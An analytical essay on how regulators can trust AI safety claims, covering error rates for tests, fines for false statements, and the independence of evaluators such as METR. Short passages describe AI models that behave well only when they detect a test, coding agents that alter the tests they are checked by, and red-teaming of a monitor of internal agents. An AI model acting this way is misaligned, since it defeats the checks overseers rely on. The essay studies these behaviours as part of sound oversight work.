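| Profit if approved | Highest error rate that deters bluffing |
|---|---|
| $500 million | 10% |
| $1 billion | 5% |
| $10 billion | 0.5% |
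| $100 billion | 0.05% |

The FDA usually wants two successful trials, which a useless drug would achieve about 0.06% of the time. By this calculation, the rule deters companies from testing drugs they know are useless when approval is worth $10 billion, but not when it is worth $100 billion. The agency sometimes accepts less, as when it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one successful trial and one failure. If one success in two trials were always enough, a useless drug would be approved almost 5% of the time, and a company could expect to make $444 million by testing a placebo if approval were worth $10 billion.

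The condition comes from Tetenov's *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016). He treats the test mainly as a way to discourage bad applications, so the right error rate depends on the money involved and the usual 5% is only a convention. In *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), he assumed that the trials cost $119 million and put the limit at 14.9% for an average drug and 2.7% for one in the top tenth by sales. Bates and colleagues chose $50 million because a bluffer would want a cheap, small trial, which makes theirs the safer assumption.

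This is also a problem for Isakov and colleagues' proposal to relax the FDA's rule for the deadliest diseases. They treated the supply of drugs as fixed, but Bates and colleagues point out that a looser rule would attract worse drugs. If useless pancreatic cancer drugs passed 27.9% of the time, a $50 million trial would deter companies from testing drugs they knew were useless only when approval was worth less than about $180 million.

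A company's decision to pay for a test is evidence of what it believes about its product. Suppose a trial costs a fifth of what approval is worth and passes 5% of useless drugs. A profit-seeking company will apply only if it thinks it has at least a 20% chance of passing. Even if the trial never fails a good drug, the company must think its drug has at least about a 16% chance of working. If companies judge their own drugs accurately, no more than about 21% of approvals will be mistakes. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, prove a general limit of this kind that also covers risk-averse companies. A press release costs almost nothing, so it is much weaker evidence of what a company believes.

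### A reward that grows with the evidence

A pass-or-fail test is a crude way to reward evidence. Bates and colleagues propose a contract under which a company pays for a trial, and the strength of the result determines how much profit the company may make. The regulator can use any schedule of permitted profits under which a worthless product earns, on average, no more than the trial cost.

To build such a schedule, the regulator needs an e-value. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines this as a score that is never negative and averages at most one if the hypothesis under test is true. Here, the hypothesis is that the product is bad. A likelihood ratio is an example of an e-value. If it costs $50 million to run a model through the tests from the last section, which gave clean, unclear or alarming results, the permitted profit is $50 million times the likelihood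 ratio in favor of safety.

| Result | Chance if dangerous | Chance if safe | Likelihood ratio | Permitted profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10% | 70% | 7 | $350 million |
| Unclear | 30% | 28% | 0.93 | $47 million |
| Alarming | 60% | 2% | 0.03 | $1.7 million |

The developer of a dangerous model would earn $50 million on average, just enough to pay for the tests, and the developer of a safe one would earn about $258 million. The government could cut the last figure to zero without weakening the deterrent. The government also doesn't need to know how many models are dangerous, the number that officials, developers and advocates argue about most. Bates and colleagues prove that only contracts of this type protect the regulator no matter how many applicants are bluffing.

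A company that cares only about profit and can choose any such schedule will choose one that pays the full profit R above some cutoff and nothing below it. A worthless product then passes with probability C / R, the same limit as before. If a product can earn only five times the cost of its trial, that probability is 20%, so the usual 5% limit is stricter than necessary and keeps out some good products.

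Evidence about a product often arrives gradually, and a company may want to stop when the results look best, which would make an ordinary significance test unreliable. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) designed contracts that deter bluffing whenever the company stops. One version pays at milestones. Suppose entry costs $50 million, and the regulator allows $100 million in profit when the likelihood ratio first reaches 5, another $200 million at 20 and another $2 billion at 100. A worthless product has at most a 1 in 5 chance of ever reaching 5, 1 in 20 of reaching 20 and 1 in 100 of reaching 100. Its expected profits from the three milestones are therefore at most $20 million, $10 million and $20 million, which together only cover the entry cost.

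The FDA doesn't cap drug companies' profits, and a government would struggle to cap what a developer earns from one AI model. But the government can limit how much it buys, and a licensing law could limit how many customers a developer serves. A developer might start with vetted laboratories and be allowed to serve more customers at each milestone.

### Good products that never apply

A strict test also keeps out good products, and the regulator may never hear of them because their makers don't apply. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, add this loss to the model and let companies choose the size of their trials. They find a critical error rate at which a company whose product is no better than existing ones would just break even by applying. Below that rate, companies with worse products don't apply, so making the test stricter only keeps out more good products.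 The best error rate is therefore never below the critical one, and it may be higher if losing good products does enough harm.

Using public data on cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines, Hossain and colleagues found that the usual 5% rule suits a drug with roughly the median revenue in its category. For a cancer drug that would bring in about $5 billion, the critical rate was between 10% and 20%. They conclude that this rule may discourage effective drugs with small markets.

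Their cost figures are rough, though, and include research and development. The median fixed cost for a cancer drug is $648 million, but someone bluffing with a placebo could skip most of the research. If the trial costs $50 million and $5 billion is at stake, the limit is 1%. A regulator should set the limit using the cost of the cheapest convincing bluff, even though this will discourage some honest companies with small markets. It could subsidize those companies' trials, but it would then have to screen applicants some other way, since the subsidy makes bluffing cheaper too.

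### Twenty private attempts

Many AI tests cost thousands of dollars. If a test costs $10,000 and a pass is worth $10 million in sales, the limit is 0.1%, which is fifty times stricter than 5%.

Tests that take few resources to run are also easy to repeat. If a model that should fail has a 5% chance of passing a test, it has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts. Twenty attempts is realistic, since Meta privately tried 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena.

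Suppose a good model passes a test 80% of the time and a bad one passes 5% of the time. If a company makes one attempt and passes, the likelihood ratio is 16, and an official who thought the model had an even chance of being good should now be 94% sure that it is. If the company makes 20 attempts and announces only that it passed, possibly in the same words, the ratio is about 1.6 and she should be 61% sure.

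Now suppose the company has to report all 20 attempts, including the 19 failures. A bad model would average one pass in 20 and a good one 16, so the full record is overwhelming evidence against the model, although the pass alone seemed to support it. The official could instead apply a stricter error rate of 0.25% to each attempt, which lowers the chance of at least one false pass in 20 attempts to about 5%. But to choose that rate, she needs to know the number of attempts, which a registry of AI tests would show.

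Companies can have good reasons to repeat a test, such as a fault in the grading software, so requiring them to report retries makes more sense than banning retries. Repeated attempts are rarely fully independent. Running the same model on the same questions twice gives nearly the same result, while changing the prompts or the model version makes a lucky result more likely.

Drug companies have less to gain from retries. Tetenov points out that if one attempt doesn't pay and every attempt costs the full amount, many attempts don't pay either. Twenty $10 million trials would cost $200 million for a 64% chance at a $100 million prize. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus similarly conclude that research testing several hypotheses should face a stricter standard to the extent that its cost doesn't rise with the number of hypotheses. Many AI tests fit this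 description because they may be expensive to build but are cheap to run again.

A regulator could instead make failure more expensive. In the $10,000 example, a deposit of about $520,000 that the developer forfeits each time it fails would make bluffing unprofitable at a 5% error rate. A developer with a good model that fails a fifth of the time would lose about $104,000 per attempt on average, a small part of its expected gain. The regulator would have to run the official test on questions the developer hadn't seen, so that a lucky pass in private practice wouldn't help the developer pass the official test.

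### Where the comparison with drugs fails

In a drug trial, random assignment lets statisticians calculate how often a useless drug would pass, but nobody knows how often a dangerous AI model would pass a safety test. Researchers can estimate it by training models to misbehave and counting how many the test catches, but models that become dangerous without such training may be harder to catch.

Dangerous models may also sell better than useless drugs. Hossain and colleagues think an ineffective drug would rarely become a blockbuster, because doctors and patients would find out that it doesn't work. But a model that could help someone build a weapon may also be the best available at ordinary work, in which case its customers would have no reason to leave.

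The model also assumes that companies know roughly how good their products are. A developer that wrongly believes its AI system is safe will apply no matter how strict the test is, and only failing the test can stop it.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, apply the license contract to AI and find another difficulty. Suppose a regulator requires a model to refuse more than 94% of dangerous requests about biology and more than 94% of those about hacking. One model refuses 99% and 91%, and another refuses 91% and 99%, so both fail. If a company sends each request to one of the two models at random, the combined service refuses 95% of both kinds and passes, although neither model has improved. A regulator that sees only the answers can't reject this blend without also rejecting a single model that refuses 95% of both. Singh and colleagues prove that a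 regulator can deter every bad model and keep every good one only if any random blend of failing models also fails, a condition that checklists of separate requirements often violate.

The most serious problem is that some systems may behave differently during tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned, and runs 1,000 tests without finding any deliberately insecure code. If a misaligned model wrote such code 1% of the time, the clean record would cut the odds of misalignment to less than one in 20,000. But if a misaligned model recognized every test and behaved well during it, a clean record would be equally likely whether or not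 the model was misaligned, and the probability would stay at 50%. If it failed to recognize one test in a hundred, the probability would fall only to about 47.5%. Such a model would nearly always pass (α is close to 100%), so a stricter pass mark would not deter claimants.

AI agents that write software may also run the tests on it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), an experiment with coding agents, recommends verifying an agent's claim that "all tests pass" and keeping the tests where the agent can't change them. Two Claude models reported the conflict in their tasks in 238 of 240 runs, so agents don't always hide such problems.

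### Fines for false statements

If a regulator can't make a test strict enough, it can make a false claim more expensive afterward. A company that cares only about money will avoid a false statement if:

gain from the statement < chance of detection × fine

If a false assurance about safety is worth $100 million to the claimant and has a one-in-five chance of being discovered, the fine must be more than $500 million for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

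California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a far lower limit. The law, reproduced online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bars developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. It applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue. Legislators added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If the chance of detection is one in five, a $1 million fine outweighs only gains below $200,000.

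SB 53 does more to raise the chance of detection. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report violations or serious dangers to the authorities. If an employee shows that such a report probably contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway.

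Securities law can cost a company much more. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If a company sold $100 billion of shares and the misstatement made their price fall 5%, investors could claim about $5 billion. The risk of such lawsuits may be one reason Anthropic kept revising the description of its research threshold in its prospectus. Regulators have also punished false claims about AI, though mostly at small firms. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't.

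Investors mainly need protection from a fall in the share price, so securities law does little about a false claim that endangers the public but doesn't lower the price. The law also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, because disclosing a risk makes it harder to sue them over it. A warning about extinction in a prospectus is therefore weaker evidence than the same warning in a document that no lawyer required.

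Consumer law covers what companies tell their customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company paid $193,000. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI writing, when independent testing had found 53%. The agency usually can't impose a civil fine for a first deceptive claim. It can order the company to stop and seek fines if the company disobeys, so a company can often keep much of the money it made from its first false claim.

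In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, a spokesperson confirmed (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands ran to 50 pages for each company and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. On October 26, the day Anthropic pitched its shares to investors, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received demands too. The documents and testimony could show whether the companies' public assurances matched what their staff knew, though an investigation isn't a finding that anyone lied.

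### Whether penalties silence honest warnings

A lawyer might advise a developer to say nothing about catastrophe, since no one can sue over a statement the company never made. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. Interviews and essays, where Amodei gave his most specific warnings, are still voluntary. The law covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, so in principle an attorney general who thought the danger was a hoax could sue a company for warning about it.

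The present fine is unlikely to frighten a large developer. If an honest warning had a 1% chance of leading to a wrongful $1 million penalty, the expected cost would be $10,000. But a $500 million fine, large enough to deter the lie in the earlier example, would raise the expected cost to $5 million, and many executives would keep quiet.

Legislators can reduce this problem by reserving heavy fines for false statements about records. A company knows how many tests it ran, what the results were and whether an agent escaped, so an honest company has little to fear from a rule against misreporting these facts. Forecasts should get much more protection. If a developer warns of a 10% chance of disaster, the disaster probably won't happen, but that wouldn't make the warning dishonest.

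An investigation can discourage warnings even if it doesn't lead to a fine. Curi notes that Anthropic had told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the administration's focus on the company seemed to bear this out. If officials investigate companies for admitting to dangers, the remaining admissions will be stronger evidence, but there will be fewer of them. The FTC began its probe in the summer, before Amodei's September essay, so it can't have started as punishment for that warning. OpenAI, which also received a subpoena, had a hacking incident to explain.

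These rules barely apply to skeptical academics or safety advocates. SB 53 binds only frontier developers, securities law mainly covers people who sell or trade investments, and the FTC has limited authority over nonprofits. The Constitution also strongly protects opinions on public questions. A professor who says that AI can't do something it already does, or a campaigner who presents a hackathon as proof of a coming pandemic, risks little more than embarrassment. Anyone who lies under oath to a congressional committee can be prosecuted, but few people who overstate or understate AI's capabilities or risks are lying.

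Fining academics and advocates for mistaken opinions would suppress far more honest speech than falsehood. Their employers, funders and publishers can still discourage carelessness, for instance by requiring them to share their data and correct their errors. A committee can also ask every witness for a few predictions with dates and probabilities, and read out the results the next time that witness testifies.

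## What makes an evaluator independent

A fine for a false statement deters nobody unless someone can find out that the statement was false. If it concerns a model that outsiders can't use, that someone is usually a third-party evaluator whom the company has let in. Nearly everyone in the dispute wants evaluators to be independent, but an evaluator can depend on a company in several ways:

- Money: the company pays the evaluator, or pays someone who does.
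- Personal ties: the evaluator's staff have friends, partners or possible future employers at the company.
- Access: the evaluator sees only what the company agrees to show.
- Control over publication: the company can block, edit or delay the report.
- Power to compel: the evaluator can't demand a document, punish a lie or stay after the company asks it to leave.

An evaluator can meet some of these criteria and not others. The federal agency that supervises national banks in the United States is funded by fees from those banks, but a bank can't withhold its fee because it dislikes a finding, so the fees give the bank little influence over the examiners. A professor who tests released models on a university grant has no obligations to the developer, but she has never had access to an unreleased model.

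### More access, less independence

An evaluator who gains more access to a company usually becomes more dependent on it. She sees more secrets, so the company wants more control over what she publishes. She also makes friends there and has more to lose if the company doesn't invite her back, while fewer outsiders can check her work.

Suppose an outsider who can test only released models would find 30% of serious dangers, and an evaluator inside the company would find 90%. Each raises a false alarm about 5% of safe models. The insider tells the public about more dangers than the outsider as long as she reports more than a third of those she finds. If she reports only half, because the company's lawyers cut the rest or because she wants to be invited back, the public still hears about 45% of serious dangers.

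Clean reports are a bigger problem. If an official puts the chance of danger at 5% and assumes that the insider reports everything, a clean report will lower her estimate to about 0.6%. But if the insider reports only half of the dangers found, the estimate should be about 3%.

METR's work for Anthropic shows how the terms can vary. In September 2026 METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. It had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the result. A month later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or cut any part of it but redacted nothing,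 and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic used its powers much more in November, when METR had far better access.

### Factories that chose their own auditors

The best evidence on how money affects auditors comes from the western Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, usually by a private firm that the plant chooses and pays. Audit teams need a new certificate every two years and may audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who file inaccurate reports can lose their certificates. Even under these seemingly strict rules, plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors presumably didn't take them.

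Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part for two years. The researchers randomly chose half of the plants in each region and changed four things for them:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
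2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a plant met the standard 29% of the time. Many of these reports put pollution just below the legal limit, where it was less likely to attract attention than a suspiciously low figure. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their pollution.

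Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly for the plants that weren't paying them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This finding matters for AI because people often defend an evaluator by vouching for its staff.

Duflo and colleagues changed all four things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They have weaker, nonexperimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

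METR takes no fee from AI companies, so it doesn't have the Gujarat auditors' main problem. But a developer still chooses whom to invite, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited again has a similar reason to please the developer. A government could assign evaluators at random from an approved pool and pay them from a levy on all developers, though few organizations know enough to qualify. Spot checks would be easier to copy. A second team could repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the first team's tests, if the developer kept the old model version and the records.

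The regulator's power would be harder to reproduce. A plant in Gujarat that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity, and no AI company faces a similar penalty for turning an evaluator away.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published the results on November 5 with a critical review of the company's August risk report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Over the study period, that is about half a year of one person's work. Brinsa adds that METR got more access than it expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests.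 METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers tasks where someone can say clearly what the model should do and grade the result. It is less informative about open-ended work, such as choosing which experiment is worth running.

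The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have climbed this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The difference may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

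METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but called this guess substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the explanation. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave this little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the computers to run it, and the experiment may fail.

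METR has an interest here too. In August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments, partly to track whether AI is starting to improve itself, and an alarming finding makes that work look more urgent. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the METR team hadn't expected much acceleration, which makes it harder to accuse them of looking for it.

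### What the redactions cost the reader

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could tell readers when it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative," METR wrote, although it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

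Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the missing details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, gave the same reason and added that the details were commercially sensitive. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

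A reader can check part of the argument but has to take METR's word for the rest. The public evidence is compatible with almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling. Most of the team settled on a doubling because of the private evidence, but nobody outside can tell how strongly that evidence supports it. Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting at a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

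He also points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further. A legislator deciding whether to slow AI development would probably want that part most. Mowshowitz endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A committee could read the full assessment in confidence, so someone outside Anthropic and METR could judge the redactions without making them public.

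### The case against METR

Amodei's September essay compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place in banks, and named METR as a possible evaluator. Four days later, Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR couldn't fill that role. The argument relies on several factual claims, most of which are true.

The most serious concern is personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. American rules for auditors of public companies mostly name relatives, jobs and investments, not friends, but they also require auditors to appear impartial to a reasonable investor. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle charges that two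 of its partners had grown too close to executives at companies they audited. Gyges's comparison is therefore reasonable. METR deserves credit for disclosing its ties, but disclosure doesn't remove them. METR could publish who stepped aside from each review and why.

Gyges's point about free tokens is also accurate, but less damaging. Developers sell the use of their models in units called tokens. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens for research. Anthropic supplied them for the autumn assessment, where METR used them mostly to analyze data. Gyges argues they could be worth millions of dollars, but METR can't sell them without abandoning its own rules, and an evaluator has to use a model to test it. The free tokens would matter more if METR came to rely on them for its other research, since Anthropic could then hurt METR by cutting them off.

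METR also has indirect financial ties to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. In 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project before becoming a separate nonprofit in 2023. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million in commitments, it is about a seventh of the total. METR could survive losing that much, though donors with similar views may have given much of the rest.

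Gyges cites METR's figure of about 35 employees, against thousands at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work on Anthropic's premises. Six people can't watch everything Anthropic does, but a few evaluators can have a large effect if nobody knows in advance what they will check and if the problems they find have consequences. The Gujarat auditors visited each plant for only about three days a year.

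Gyges's case is hardest to answer on the point that no one has to act when METR finds a problem. Bank examiners can't send anyone to prison, as Gyges suggests, but they can demand a bank's records, and obstructing them is a federal crime. Anthropic can stop working with METR, however forthright METR is. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, written when the organization was younger, METR said that it had not meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. In 2025 it added that its review practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

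American stockbrokers largely police themselves through an industry body, and nuclear power companies inspect one another's plants, so Gyges goes too far in claiming that societies mostly limit self-regulation to entertainment. But both industries also answer to government agencies, which supports Gyges's main point.

A month after the essay, Anthropic published its terms, which answer part of it. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR's embedded team can see roughly what the company's risk staff see, and Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The company also wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in it or depend on it financially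 or operationally. By that standard, the free tokens, laptops and desks METR receives deserve some scrutiny. So does Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, which has had a large commercial partnership with the company since 2025.

METR's record also counts in its favor. It publicly criticized both Anthropic's August wording and the earlier staff survey, which an evaluator serving the company would rarely do. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic both times that the risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when METR concludes that a model is too dangerous to use.

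### Four assessors at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The table compares these terms with those of METR's work at Anthropic.

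| Review or agreement in 2026 | What the evaluator sees | What the company can do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 evaluation | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of testing | Review and edit the text, subject to METR's approval |
| Review of misalignment risk | The internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part |
| Assessment of research speed | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Redact any non-public information |
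| Anthropic's terms for embedded staff | Roughly what its own risk staff see | Redact within set categories, without a veto |
| OpenAI's agreements | What falls within each agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

OpenAI's right to redact looks broader than the one in Anthropic's October terms, because "confidential" could cover nearly everything inside an AI company. METR did most of its work on Anthropic's research speed before those terms were public, and the right to redact that it described was also broader. The next assessment will show whether the set categories in the October terms leave more of the evidence in place. They might not, because a company can describe much of its training data and methods as details of architecture.

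By choosing four assessors, OpenAI relies less on any one of them. They can catch one another's mistakes, as the technical agency caught the Gujarat auditors', only if their scopes overlap. METR works for both companies, so its reassurances about them aren't independent of each other. Goodfire's tie is more unusual, since Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in its 2025 funding round.

Even without legal power, evaluators have changed what OpenAI does. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and had found several new weaknesses. Among other gaps, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, when the work began. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors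 all of these runs for its most capable models. OpenAI could have ignored the findings, but the public would have been able to see that it had.

### Publishing evidence as well as verdicts

People who distrust an evaluator have less to worry about if they can see its evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. She thinks talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because the claims are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. In her view, evaluators should instead investigate open questions and produce new evidence, as scientists do.

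She expects three benefits. Competing companies could learn from each other's safety work, which is hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from speed, could help set safety standards. And outsiders could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

The last benefit bears most directly on Gyges's complaint. An evaluator's social ties matter much less when readers can follow her reasoning from the evidence than when they must trust her verdict. They would still have to trust her not to invent evidence or leave out the inconvenient parts. Cotra's proposal would also make her own employer easier to criticize, which counts slightly in the proposal's favor.

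Cotra admits that complete openness is impossible. METR's August report on the attack by OpenAI's agents described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Even so, she thinks a careful reader could interpret the evidence roughly as well as she can. Her colleagues' assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks after her essay, falls well short of that standard.

Trade secrecy is the usual obstacle to disclosure, and Anthropic's reason for its redactions shows why it is hard to challenge. If faster AI research is dangerous, withholding details that would help rivals speed up may protect the public, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. Outsiders can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction. Publishing evidence about safeguards is easier to defend, because a rival that copies a good safeguard makes everyone safer.

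Delaying publication would protect many secrets, because the field changes every few months and a training figure from October 2026 may be of little use to a rival by the end of 2027. The evaluator could write the full report now and publish its hash, a short string of characters computed from the text. Changing even a comma would change the hash, so readers could later check that the report hadn't been altered. A delayed report wouldn't help a legislator who has to vote next month, but an evaluator would take more care if it knew that the evidence would eventually be public.

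In the meantime, somebody other than the evaluator should compare the full version of a report with the public one. METR did this for Anthropic in 2025, when the company gave it both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage risk, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). When METR writes the report, a government agency or a second evaluator would have to make the comparison.

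The risk of misuse is a better reason for secrecy than commercial interest, and delaying publication doesn't always remove that risk. A recipe for a virus stays dangerous long after a training figure has gone out of date. When evidence is dangerous in this way, the public can have only the conclusion, a description of the tests and the names of the people who checked them. Software flaws fall in between, because researchers can usually publish them safely once users have installed a fix.

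### A discovery with the method withheld

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models and told the American government first. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they didn't disclose the algorithms or methods. They wrote that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses didn't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

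Withholding the method was reasonable, since publishing it could help criminals before anyone had replaced the weak algorithms. But the secrecy left people guessing which algorithms were affected, and Bitcoin's price fell sharply, perhaps because investors feared the worst. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the work didn't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

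Both companies gain from looking brilliant, and Anthropic was selling shares at the time, but there are reasons to believe them. They would look foolish if someone showed, after the new standards arrived, that the old ones had been fine. Also, three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch.

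Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, as The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). It too saw no immediate threat. The agency has no investors, and few bodies are better qualified to judge. It is part of the intelligence service GCHQ, whose mathematicians secretly invented public-key encryption a few years before academics did. GCHQ also reads other people's messages, which gives it some reason to keep quiet about weak codes, so confirming the discovery went partly against the agency's interest.

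But the agency learned of the discovery from the American government, which had learned of it from the companies. How much the agency's statement adds to the evidence depends on what the Americans passed on. If they shared the mathematics, British experts could check each step, and it wouldn't matter who had briefed them. If they shared only the conclusion, the agency was mostly repeating it.

Suppose an agency that checked the mathematics would confirm 95% of valid discoveries and 2% of invalid ones, while an agency that relied on its ally would confirm 95% of valid discoveries and 90% of invalid ones. The likelihood ratio is about 48 in the first case and barely above 1 in the second. An official who was already 80% sure that a discovery was valid should become 99.5% sure if the agency checked, and 81% sure if it relied on its ally. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, the ratio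 is about 2 and she should be 89% sure. That is probably too cautious, because an agency that calls a discovery "new and valid" risks its own reputation if the mathematics is wrong.

The companies could also prove a good deal without revealing how the attack works. If the attack can break a real key, a skeptic could generate one and challenge them to recover it. An attack that poses no immediate threat may be too slow for that, but they could try it on a smaller key and let outside mathematicians check whether ordinary methods would have worked too. A legislator could more easily ask the British agency whether its own mathematicians worked through the attack or took the Americans' word for it.
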